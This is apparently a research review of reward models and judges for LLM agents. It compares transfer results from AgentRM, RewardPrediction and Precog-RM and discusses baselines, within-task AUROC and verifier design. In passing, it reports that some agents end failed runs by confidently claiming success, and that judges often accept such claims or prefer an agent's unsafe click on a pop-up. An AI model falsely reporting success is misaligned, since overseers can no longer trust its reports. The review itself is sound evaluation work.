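Greedy decoding is a reasonable baseline for a developer deciding whether to use best-of-5. The right baseline for measuring how well the reward model chooses is the average score of the five sampled attempts, which is what a random choice would get on average. Greedy decoding is a poor baseline for this purpose because sampled attempts can be much better or worse than the greedy one.

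Oh and colleagues report both baselines for Gemma4-4B. On WebShop, it scored 32.0% with greedy decoding and averaged 41.6% over eight sampled attempts. On AgentDojo, a tool-use benchmark, it scored 48.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 38.8% over the samples. Compared with greedy decoding, a reward model that picked among the samples at random would appear to gain almost 10 points on WebShop and lose almost 10 on AgentDojo.

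Across their four benchmarks, these differences nearly cancelled out. Gemma4-4B averaged 33.4% with greedy decoding and 33.1% with random choice, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged 54.6% and 54.7%. The baseline therefore probably doesn't fully explain AgentRM's overall gain of 8.8 points, but the changes in individual environments are much harder to interpret.

On Pddl, for example, the outcome-trained reward model scored 26.0 and the prompted judge 22.9, both far below greedy decoding. The sampled attempts may have been poor, in which case AgentRM could have chosen well among them and still scored below greedy decoding. Two other results on Pddl support this explanation. The score kept rising as the reward model chose among more attempts, and it reached 41.4 with beam search, which keeps the five most promising unfinished runs at each step and samples five next actions for each. A developer can settle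 the question by reporting the average and the best scores of the sampled attempts, which requires no extra rollouts.

### Transfer to other agents

All of AgentRM's training states came from one fine-tuned 8B agent. Xia and colleagues also used the reward model with five other agents, including AgentGen, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on synthetic tasks. The last two columns are simple averages of the changes in each environment.

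| Agent | Greedy decoding | Best-of-5 | Average change, three training environments | Average change, six held-out environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | +4.0 | +5.4 |
| AgentGen | 38.6 | 44.4 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | +7.6 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | +10.7 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | +19.1 | +8.0 |

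Xia and colleagues emphasise that the reward model helped the 70B agent more than the 8B agent that supplied its data. This is encouraging for developers who want to use data from a cheap agent to judge an expensive one, but the additional benefit came entirely from the three training environments. In the held-out environments, the 70B agent gained slightly less than the 8B agent.

Qwen2.5-14B is the only agent in the table outside the Llama family. On ToolQuery, its score fell by 31.7 points, from 80.0 to 48.3, while four of the five Llama-based agents improved. In the other five held-out environments, Qwen gained 9.4 points on average. Qwen may write tool calls in a way that misled a reward model trained on Llama's, or its sampled attempts may have been much worse than its greedy one. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the loss on ToolQuery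 is large enough to rule out best-of-5 for that task, even though Qwen gained 7.2 points overall, so a developer needs to check each combination of agent and environment separately.

### What the reward model reads

AgentRM's input normally includes the agent's reasoning, its actions and every observation except the one that follows the last action. Removing all the observations lowered the overall score only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing just the reasoning lowered it to 61.1, and removing both lowered it to 58.3. Xia and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies mainly on actions, and that leaving out the rest would save compute without much loss in performance.

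A less favourable explanation is that the reward model may have learned shortcuts on WebShop, for example that successful agents choose options before they buy, or that they take a typical number of steps. It scored 62.4 whether or not it could read the product pages and the agent's reasoning, even though clicks alone can't confirm that a cable is two metres long. A length-only baseline would have helped to check for this. Actions alone were clearly not enough in Maze, where removing both the observations and the reasoning cut the score from 80 to 44.

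### More data or more variety

AgentRM scored 57.6 when trained on about 4,000 states and 61.5 when trained on the full 353,000, a gain of 3.9 points from 88 times as much data. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of states, by about 2 points for every tenfold increase, and showed no sign of levelling off. About 1% of the data was enough to produce more than half of the gain over greedy decoding. All the training states came from the same three environments, so these results measure the benefit of more data rather than more variety.

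The evidence on variety comes from three reward models that Xia and colleagues trained on one environment each. The table shows the change in best-of-5 scores after this training:

| Reward model trained on | Tested on WebShop | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

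These changes can't be compared directly with the main results because Xia and colleagues don't name the baseline. If it were the greedy score, the 16.3-point gain on ScienceWorld would put the WebShop model far above the joint model. They contrast the changes with the effect of fine-tuning the agent itself on WebShop, which lowered its scores by 34.3 points on ALFWorld and 44.4 on ScienceWorld. They conclude that reward models generalise more robustly than fine-tuned agents. Part of the difference comes from the method itself, because a bad reward model can only choose the worst of the agent's attempts, while bad fine-tuning can make every attempt worse.

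The WebShop model transferred best, but it also had by far the most instructions. It may have done better because web shopping teaches more general lessons, or only because it had more data. Data volume alone doesn't explain the results, since the ALFWorld model transferred worst despite having more than twice as many instructions as the ScienceWorld model. Xia and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's pass-or-fail rewards are less informative than the partial credit in the other two environments.

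Across the nine environments, the joint model usually beat the single-environment models, which Xia and colleagues present as evidence that diverse tasks matter. But the joint model was also trained on 1.4 times as many instructions as the WebShop model, 4.9 times as many as the ALFWorld model and 10.9 times as many as the ScienceWorld model. The appendix reports no single-environment models trained on the same amount of data as the joint one. If a tenfold increase in data adds 2 points here too, the additional data alone would add about 0.3, 1.4 and 2.1 points respectively. Much larger leads would suggest that variety helped, but the paper shows this comparison only as a bar chart without values.

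A fair test would keep the total number of training instructions fixed. For example, one reward model could train on 1,113 WebShop instructions and another on 371 from each of the three environments. Shum and colleagues ran similar controlled comparisons for coding data.

One of the paper's robustness tests probably doesn't show whether the reward model needs ALFWorld data. Xia and colleagues report retraining without any ALFWorld data, and their success rate on ALFWorld stays at 54.5%, while the average share of each task completed stays at 67.7%. A retrained reward model would be unlikely to reproduce both figures exactly. The most likely explanation is that they removed ALFWorld only from the agent's training data, which would have changed nothing because this agent was not fine-tuned.

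Even with equal amounts of data, three training environments are too few to show how the benefit grows with diversity. Xia and colleagues have results for one environment and for three, but none for two. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are also similar, so the joint model was trained on less variety than three distinct environments would provide. AgentRM shows that training on a few environments can help in some others, but not how much a fourth or a tenth would add. Later transfer results from RewardPrediction and Precog-RM conflict.

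## Whether diverse training data helps on new tasks and new agents

New tasks, new environments, new domains and new agents are separate tests of a reward model, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

Training clearly helps on new tasks, and training on several agents helps with a new agent. The evidence is conflicting for new environments and domains. AgentRM improved results in five of six unfamiliar environments, but two studies from 2026 found that reward models did badly outside their training environments.

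### RewardPrediction: five environments, one at a time

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained a separate reward model in each of five text environments and tested every model in all five. Three of the environments, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, are the ones AgentRM trained on. The other two are TextWorld, which generates text adventures, and BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given arrangement.

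Their benchmark, RewardPrediction, has 2,454 trajectories, half of them successes and half failures. The successes are expert demonstrations, which people supplied for WebShop. The researchers added up to three random actions to each demonstration so that a model could not infer the reward from its length. The failures come from choosing actions at random, so no trajectory comes from an LLM agent. The true reward stays at 0 throughout a failure. In a success, it rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the expert's steps, so the rewards after five correct actions on the cable task would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

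Each reward model is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 35,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Shen and colleagues measured its errors by EPIC distance (Equivalent Policy-Invariant Comparison), which they calculate as:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The distance is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.707 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated, so lower is better. Bold figures in the table show each model's distance in its own training environment.

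| Training data | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | **0.212** | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | **0.305** | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | **0.242** | 0.706 | 0.707 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | **0.472** | 0.556 |
| TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | **0.203** |
| All five | **0.178** | **0.283** | **0.285** | **0.489** | **0.177** |
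| None (assume steady progress) | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 |

The single-environment models averaged 0.287 in their own environments and 0.600 in the others. The last row shows a rule that ignores what the agent does and assumes every trajectory progresses steadily from 0 to 1. This rule averaged 0.540, better than 16 of the 20 transfers to a new environment. The WebShop model did worst, with no correlation to the true rewards in three of the four other environments.

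Shen and colleagues report an average increase in error of 138%, but the table gives somewhat less. Average error rises from 0.287 in the training environments to 0.600 in new ones, an increase of 109%. Averaging the five models' individual increases gives 132%, because this method gives more weight to models with very low error in their training environment. The TextWorld model's error rose by 203% and the BlocksWorld model's by only 15%, mainly because the BlocksWorld model already had high error in its training environment. The paper doesn't explain how the average was calculated, but average error at least doubles by any of these methods.

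The reported errors on environments the reward models were trained on may be slightly too low. The ALFWorld test tasks come from ALFWorld's training set, and the paper's description of the data doesn't make clear whether the reward models had already trained on those tasks.

The model trained on all five environments averaged 0.282, close to the 0.287 average of the five specialists. It did better than the specialists in three environments and worse in two, although it trained on five times as many pairs. One small model can therefore learn to judge several environments about as well as specialists can, but the added variety made little difference in familiar environments. Because the model had seen every test environment, this result doesn't show whether variety helps in new ones.

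### StateFactory, an alternative without training

Shen and colleagues propose avoiding the transfer problem by not training a reward model at all. Their method, StateFactory, uses a general language model to keep track of the environment and compares its current state with the goal:

1. After each action, the language model updates a list of relevant objects and their attributes, such as a cable's colour and length.
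2. It turns the instruction into a list of the same form and revises that list as the run continues.
3. For each object in the goal, the program finds the best match in the current state. The match score is the similarity of the objects' names multiplied by the average similarity of their attributes. A text-embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, measures these similarities.
4. The reward is the average match score over all the objects in the goal.

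Suppose the goal is a black cable, two metres long, with the status "ordered". The agent has ordered a white one, and the embedding model gives "white" and "black" a similarity of 0.5. If the name, length and status match perfectly, the reward is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83, whereas a correct order would score 1. StateFactory therefore measures progress, and a developer who needs a pass or fail would have to choose a cut-off.

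With the open model gpt-oss-20b, StateFactory averaged 0.297, close to the reward model trained on all five environments. Prompting the same language model as an ordinary judge gave 0.322, so most of StateFactory's advantage over the transferred reward models comes from using a capable general model. StateFactory did better than the judge on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop but worse on BlocksWorld and TextWorld. StateFactory also needs several model calls at each step.

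Breaking the state into separate attributes lowered the distance to 0.30, compared with 0.57 for raw observations, 0.43 for a written summary of the state and 0.35 for a list of objects. A weak embedding model raised the distance to 0.45. Shen and colleagues chose the embedding model that did best on this benchmark, so StateFactory may do slightly worse elsewhere.

Using StateFactory to rank an agent's possible next actions raised the agent's success rate from 34% to 56% on ALFWorld, from 23% to 35% on ScienceWorld and from 85% to 93% on BlocksWorld. The only comparison was with an agent that had no ranking, so these gains don't show whether StateFactory is a better guide than a prompted judge.

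### How Precog-RM judges a new task

Gill and colleagues built a reward model, Precog-RM, that needs a few labelled rollouts of every new task. It works as follows:

1. A frozen embedding model, which training never changes, turns each action and each observation into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small encoder with two layers combines these lists into one list of 128 numbers for the whole trajectory. This is the only part that training changes.
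3. For a new task, the developer labels a few rollouts, normally four passes and four failures. The encoder processes them, and the program averages the passes into one reference point and the failures into another.
4. The score of any further trajectory depends on its distance d from each reference point:

P(pass) = exp(−d_pass) / (exp(−d_pass) + exp(−d_fail))

If a new cable order is at a distance of 1 from the passes and 2 from the failures, its score is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73.

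Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (function calls over several turns) and AgentClinic (simulated medical consultations). The agents ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini. Each agent attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers held out a third of the tasks. They calculated AUROC within each task, so the encoder could not raise its score by recognising easy tasks.

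Training helped a great deal on new tasks from a familiar benchmark. The encoders trained on one benchmark with all three agents averaged an AUROC of 0.865 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.771 for an encoder with random weights. The untrained encoder does fairly well because the embeddings already group similar text and the labelled rollouts show which groups tend to pass. Neither figure applies to a developer who can't label any rollouts of the new task.

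### A second agent improves transfer to a third

To test transfer to new agents, Gill and colleagues trained encoders on one or two of the agents and tested them on another. The test tasks were new but came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks.

| Agent in the test | Trained on one other agent | Trained on both other agents | Trained on the same agent only |
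|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768–0.776 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814–0.820 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763–0.826 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

Adding a second agent to the training data helped in every case and closed more than half of the gap to training on the test agent itself. Training on one other agent raised AUROC by only 0.024 over the untrained encoder's 0.771, and adding the second agent raised it by another 0.040.

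Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to agent diversity alone, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and every encoder trained for 10,000 rounds. But some of the gain may come from more tasks and more data. They used a task for training only if an agent had at least eight passes and eight failures on it, and different agents met that condition on different tasks. On BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini supplied 36 usable tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied 93, so adding DeepSeek brought in at least 57 new tasks and many more distinct trajectories, as well as a new agent.

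The result also applies only to new language models, because Gill and colleagues did not vary the scaffold. An unfamiliar scaffold worsened EarlyEval's predictions of success more than an unfamiliar model did.

### Training on other benchmarks makes Precog-RM worse

The result was the opposite on new benchmarks. The table shows AUROC on held-out tasks, averaged over the three agents, all of which are in the training data.

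| Training data | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| One of the other benchmarks | 0.763–0.796 | 0.745–0.777 | 0.617–0.619 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| The same benchmark only | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |

In all nine tests on a benchmark left out of training, the trained encoder did worse than the untrained one. Average AUROC was 0.720 after training on one other benchmark and 0.734 after training on two, compared with 0.771 without training. Most of the small improvement from adding the second benchmark was on τ²-Bench. Two benchmarks are too few to show whether ten would help.

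A smaller experiment supports the view that training itself hurt performance. Gill and colleagues trained encoders on one agent's τ²-Bench rollouts and tested them on the other two benchmarks. AUROC fell from 0.740 with no training to 0.716 after 800 rounds, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. They ran each version only once, but the decline is steady. They suggest that the encoder overwrites useful information in the embeddings as it specialises.

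AgentClinic is also a difficult test because its outcomes are partly random. Gill and colleagues regenerated the final diagnosis ten times from each consultation, and 17% to 34% of rollouts, depending on the agent, produced both right and wrong diagnoses. No reward model could fully predict those outcomes from the consultation. This randomness can't explain the poor transfer to the other two benchmarks.

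As with RewardPrediction, training on all the domains together did little harm. The encoder trained on all three benchmarks was at most 0.015 below the specialists. A developer who knows which domains the reward model will judge can therefore include them all in one training set.

Gill and colleagues also used Precog-RM to save compute in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench's retail tasks with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Precog-RM stopped an attempt once it was confident of the outcome and supplied its prediction as the reward. Ordinary GRPO raised the agent's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. The most cautious Precog-RM setting saved 10.1% of the compute and reached 35.6%, while another saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%. Gill and colleagues emphasise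 that the second result is within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO, but this is weak evidence of equal performance with only three runs per setting, and the agent's improvement was about a fifth smaller.

### Possible reasons for the conflict with AgentRM

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | AgentRM | RewardPrediction | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Language model, 8B parameters | Language model, 1.5B parameters | Small encoder on frozen embeddings |
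| Training trajectories | An agent's own attempts, through tree search | Expert demonstrations and random actions | Three agents' own passes and failures |
| Training environments in transfer tests | One or three | One | One or two benchmarks |
| Labels from the new task | None | None | Four passes and four failures |
| Measure | Score of the attempt chosen from five | EPIC distance | AUROC within each task |
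| Baseline | One greedy attempt | Assumed steady progress | The same encoder, untrained |
| Result in new environments | Better in 5 of 6 | Worse in 16 of 20 | Worse in 9 of 9 |

The best-supported explanation is that the measures and baselines differ. On RewardPrediction, the steady-progress rule is a strong baseline because the true rewards of successful trajectories rise steadily. But it gives every finished trajectory a score of 1, so it cannot choose between them in best-of-N. A transferred reward model could have a worse EPIC distance than the rule and still choose better attempts.

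The true rewards in a failed trajectory never change, so a correlation can't be calculated from that trajectory alone. Shen and colleagues probably calculated it over each success and its failed partner together. For two seven-step trajectories, this method gives the steady-progress rule a distance of 0.54, the same as its published average. It gives a distance of 0.30 to a reward model that assigns 1 to every step of a success and 0 to every step of a failure. That model would always choose the right attempt, but its distance would be slightly worse than the in-domain average of 0.287.

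This doesn't show that the transferred models would have been useful for best-of-N. Most of their scores had some correlation with the true rewards in new environments, but giving higher scores to later steps could have been enough to produce it. Shen and colleagues could check without any new training by counting how often each model scores the finished success above the finished failure.

Different baselines can't explain the whole conflict, because two of the studies also compared trained with untrained models. Xia and colleagues found that AgentRM chose better than an untrained Llama 3 8B in five of the six new environments, by an average of 6.9 points over all six. Training on other environments therefore helped AgentRM but harmed Precog-RM. One possible reason is that AgentRM started as a language model that could already relate an agent's actions to an instruction, while Precog-RM's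 encoder started with random weights. Another is that Precog-RM's untrained version already had eight labelled rollouts of the new task, so training had less to add. Neither study tested these explanations.

Easy negatives plausibly explain the poor transfer on RewardPrediction. Experts and random agents differ in so many ways that a reward model could tell them apart just by learning which objects or commands are typical of experts in one environment. However, the test failures also came from random agents, so the models failed to transfer even this easy distinction. Precog-RM learned from real agents' failures and still did worse on new benchmarks, so transfer can be poor without random negatives. Finding out whether better negatives would have helped on RewardPrediction would require training the same model on both kinds.

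The evidence on model size is weak. Gill and colleagues trained encoders of different sizes on one agent's τ²-Bench rollouts and tested them on the other two benchmarks. AUROC fell from 0.716 with one layer to 0.687 with two and 0.659 with four, but it rose from 0.679 to 0.701 as they widened the encoder's output from 32 numbers to 256. They ran each version only once, and the encoders are tiny compared with a language model, so the results are of little use for comparing a 1.5B-parameter model with an 8B one. The 1.5B model on RewardPrediction had enough capacity to judge all five environments after training on them. A larger model might learn more general rules from the same data, but that is a guess.

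Similarity between environments doesn't explain the conflict well, because AgentRM and RewardPrediction share three environments and still disagree. In AgentRM's tests, the model trained on WebShop transferred best to the other two, but on RewardPrediction it transferred worst. Similarity may still affect individual results. AgentRM gained a lot on BabyAI, which resembles two of its training environments, and the best transfer on RewardPrediction was from ALFWorld to TextWorld, which both involve moving and using household objects. But Precog-RM did not transfer between τ²-Bench and BFCLv3, which both consist mainly of tool calls.

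Research on training agents also suggests that obvious similarity between environments is a poor guide to how well training transfers. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested them in the others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more on ScienceWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld looks more like ScienceWorld. Agents transferred better from environments that had long, detailed observations and required more planning. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there were only four environments. But Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the observations during training, and this consistently improved transfer. A developer could try the same with a reward model, though the result may not carry over from agents.

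Differences in what the studies held out also explain little of the difference in their results. All three tested on new environments. RewardPrediction and Precog-RM used familiar kinds of agent, so unfamiliar agents can't explain their poor results. In its main test, AgentRM trained on three environments, which might have helped, but its models trained on a single environment also transferred in some cases.

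### The missing experiment

To test whether diversity helps, a developer would keep the amount of training data fixed, draw it from more domains, and always evaluate on a domain left out of training. No published study appears to have done this for a reward model that judges whether agents succeeded. Precog-RM comes closest. It compares training on one benchmark with training on two for the same number of rounds, but adding the second benchmark also increased the number of distinct trajectories.

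Two related studies held out one domain at a time but didn't vary the number of training domains. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a model to find errors in trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks. The model beat an untrained baseline on household-style tasks, which were not in its training data. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether a web agent had broken a given rule. Its accuracy was about 93% on domains included in its training and 90.8% on held-out ones.

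The second result suggests that small models can transfer, but the test was fairly easy. All five domains were websites in WebArena, one agent produced all the trajectories, and the input included the rule to check. Judging whether an agent completed an unfamiliar task requires more knowledge of the domain than checking whether it clicked "Delete" without confirmation, which is much the same on any website. The labels also had errors (human reviewers agreed with only 89.8% of a sample), so small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret.

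Studies of agents come closer to the right design. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), computer-use agents trained on 3,000 trajectories did modestly better when the trajectories came from 80 environments rather than 10. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compared command-line agents trained on 9,000 trajectories. The agent trained on every domain scored 29 on TerminalBench, while agents trained with one domain left out scored between 13 and 28. The omitted domains probably overlapped with the benchmark's tasks, so this result shows the value of covering the test domains rather than transfer to new ones.

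Diverse training data doesn't always help agents. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trains agents on visual tasks, broad training sets transferred well on single-response tasks, but training on one multi-turn game rarely helped on another and sometimes hurt. The most relevant positive result may be from *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), because it measured agents' predictions of future reward, which are much like step values. Agents trained on more varied tasks initially made smaller prediction errors on new tasks. However, these were not language agents, and the new tasks were in the same world as the old ones.

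The RewardPrediction environments would be enough for a first version of the missing experiment. A developer could train one reward model on every combination of one to four environments and test it on each environment left out:

| Training environments | Pairs from each | Total pairs | Reward models | Transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 10 | 30 |
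| 3 | about 11,700 | 35,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 8,750 | 35,000 | 5 | 5 |

Shen and colleagues have already trained the five models in the first row, each in 4 to 10 hours on two GPUs. At the same average time per model, training the other 25 would take about 315 GPU-hours. Testing every combination matters, since a model trained on a single set of four environments might do well only because one of them closely resembles the test.

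The experiment would be more informative with trajectories from the same few LLM agents in every environment, since random failures are too easy to judge. The numbers of distinct tasks and pairs should both stay fixed. The main measure should be accuracy on pairs of attempts at the same task, compared with an untrained model and a length-only baseline. If accuracy on the missing environment rose from the first row to the last, diversity would be the most likely cause.

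A second series could keep 35,000 pairs from each environment, so that the total grows with each environment added. This would be closer to what developers do, because they usually add a new domain to their existing data instead of replacing part of it. Comparing the two series would show how much of any improvement comes from variety and how much from volume. Five environments would still be too few to predict the effect of adding a twentieth.

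## Testing the reward model and renewing its data

A finished reward model should be able to rank different attempts at a task that its builders kept out of training. A score that pools attempts at many tasks can be high even when the model can't rank attempts at the same task.

### Why pooled scores mislead

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It passes the easy one nine times and the hard one once. The reward model recognises which task is easy but learns nothing from the attempts themselves, so it gives every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1. Pooling the attempts gives ten successes and ten failures, or 100 comparisons:

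| Success from | Failure from | Comparisons | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Right | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90. Within each task, every score is the same, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50 and best-of-ten with this model picks at random. SWE-Gym's older verifier probably had a milder version of this problem.

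The developer gets a within-task score by calculating AUROC separately for each task that has at least one success and one failure, counting ties as half, and averaging over tasks. A task with one success and nine failures provides only nine comparisons, so the average needs many tasks to be stable. Error bars should come from resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task resemble one another.

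### Reporting best-of-N

A best-of-N score means little without the average score of a random choice and the score of a perfect choice from the same attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for two coding benchmarks. The last column is the gain over a random choice, divided by the largest possible gain.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
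|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The verifier's scores were the highest reported on both benchmarks at the time, but they were mostly due to the agents. On Terminal-Bench, the verifier's choices added three solved tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.5, solves 76.8% of the issues by itself, and the verifier improved on that by 1.4 percentage points, or seven issues.

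The perfect-choice score rises with the number of attempts, so the last column compares reward models fairly only if they choose from the same attempts. A developer should also check whether a gain could be due to chance, as a gain of three tasks out of 89 might be.

### What benchmarks of judges show

Ready-made benchmarks show how well existing models judge agents, but their results become outdated quickly. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 1,136 pairs of single steps, which cover perception, planning and safety in settings that range from web pages to driving and Minecraft. Ten models wrote the responses, three small models helped filter out pairs of unsuitable difficulty, and three graduate students removed mislabelled pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61.6% overall, GPT-4o 61.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

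The safety scores were much worse. On pairs in which a pop-up could lure a web agent into an unsafe click, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the safe response only 15% of the time and GPT-4o 17.5%. Both scores are far below 50%, so the judges consistently preferred the wrong response, although the scores may be lower because the pairs were selected to be hard for small models. GPT-5 scored 85% on the refusal pairs in Plan-RewardBench, which suggests that newer models are better at judging safety, but refusing a harmful request is a different skill from ignoring a pop-up.

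*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested judges on agents that operate desktop software through screenshots. The judges decided whether whole trajectories succeeded, in a set of 139 successes and 133 failures from seven agent models. They also decided whether single actions helped, in a set of 182 good and 164 bad actions. Human annotators labelled both sets and counted a trajectory as a failure if it left harmful side effects. For the action set, the annotators looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that seemed reasonable.

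All seven judges were open models available in 2025. The best, GLM-4.5V, was right about 82.0% of trajectories but only 67.9% of actions. The team examined 53 of its mistakes on trajectories:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 36% | The judge sees that a setting is correct, then argues itself out of the verdict |
| Reading the screen | 30% | It misses that the agent left the last few characters without strikethrough |
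| Identifying actions | 17% | It overlooks that the agent clicked "OK" |
| Knowledge of the software | 15% | It confuses enlarging text with magnifying the screen |
| Evidence absent from the screenshots | 2% | Nothing on screen shows the size of a compressed file |

More training data of the right kind could reduce the first four types of error, but reducing the last type requires a program that reads the file.

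SE-WSM, the only judge in the test trained specifically to evaluate computer-use agents, did worse than the general model it started from. It judged 54.8% of trajectories correctly, compared with 59.6% for the general model, and recognised only one in five successes. It had been trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, with labels from GPT-4o. The team blames the narrow data, but the model was not clearly better on Chrome tasks, so weak labels may also have contributed.

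*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that includes frontier models, compared 27 judges on 1,019 computer-use trajectories from web, mobile, Ubuntu and Windows environments. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 89.5%. On a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly trajectories on which the annotators had disagreed, their accuracy fell to 69.7% and 67.3%. About 70% of the hard cases are failures, so a judge that rejected every trajectory would score about as well as the best judge, although Claude Opus 4.8 was equally accurate on successes and failures.

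Two thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks that the judges accepted as successes. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own text. Removing the record of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%. Repeating the same judgments with some randomness changed 6% to 9%, so the choice of screenshots made little difference beyond noise. A reward model's training data and test set both need failed runs that end with the agent confidently claiming success.

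A better procedure can also help a judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier in which a model writes success criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks for side effects separately. On 106 trajectories labelled by outside annotators, this verifier wrongly passed 8% of failures, while two earlier procedures using the same model passed 26% and 28%. It agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but it rejected 31% of successes. On the researchers' own 140 trajectories it wrongly passed 1% of failures, but they had used that set to develop the verifier, so the 106 trajectories are the fairer test.

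### A baseline that needs no training

A trained reward model should beat a good general model used with care. Kwok and colleagues' verifier is a suitable baseline because it needs no training and works in several domains.

An ordinary judge reports the single most likely score. The verifier instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score and calculates their average:

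expected score = Σ (probability of score g × g)

Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gives the correct cable order a 0.9 probability of a 5 and a 0.1 probability of a 4, and gives the white-cable order probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, so both orders get a 5, but their expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6. Kwok and colleagues use 20 levels and score coding attempts separately on meeting the requirements, correct output and absence of errors. They repeat each evaluation eight times and average the results.

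The verifier reads two trajectories at a time, so choosing among 20 attempts by comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons. A tournament reduces this number:

1. The program arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels out any preference for a position.
2. The attempts with the best average results become pivots.
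3. The program compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The attempt with the best average result wins.

Each comparison produces a probability rather than a win or a loss. The program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to them. The two cable orders would have scores of 0.975 and 0.9, so the correct order would receive a probability of 0.52 and the other 0.48.

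A tournament with three pivots needs at most 74 comparisons for 20 attempts. In a Terminal-Bench test with 20 attempts per task, random choice scored 52.6%, the tournament 66.2% and comparing every pair 67.4%. The gain over random choice is much larger than with five attempts, partly because the agent was weaker and left more room for improvement.

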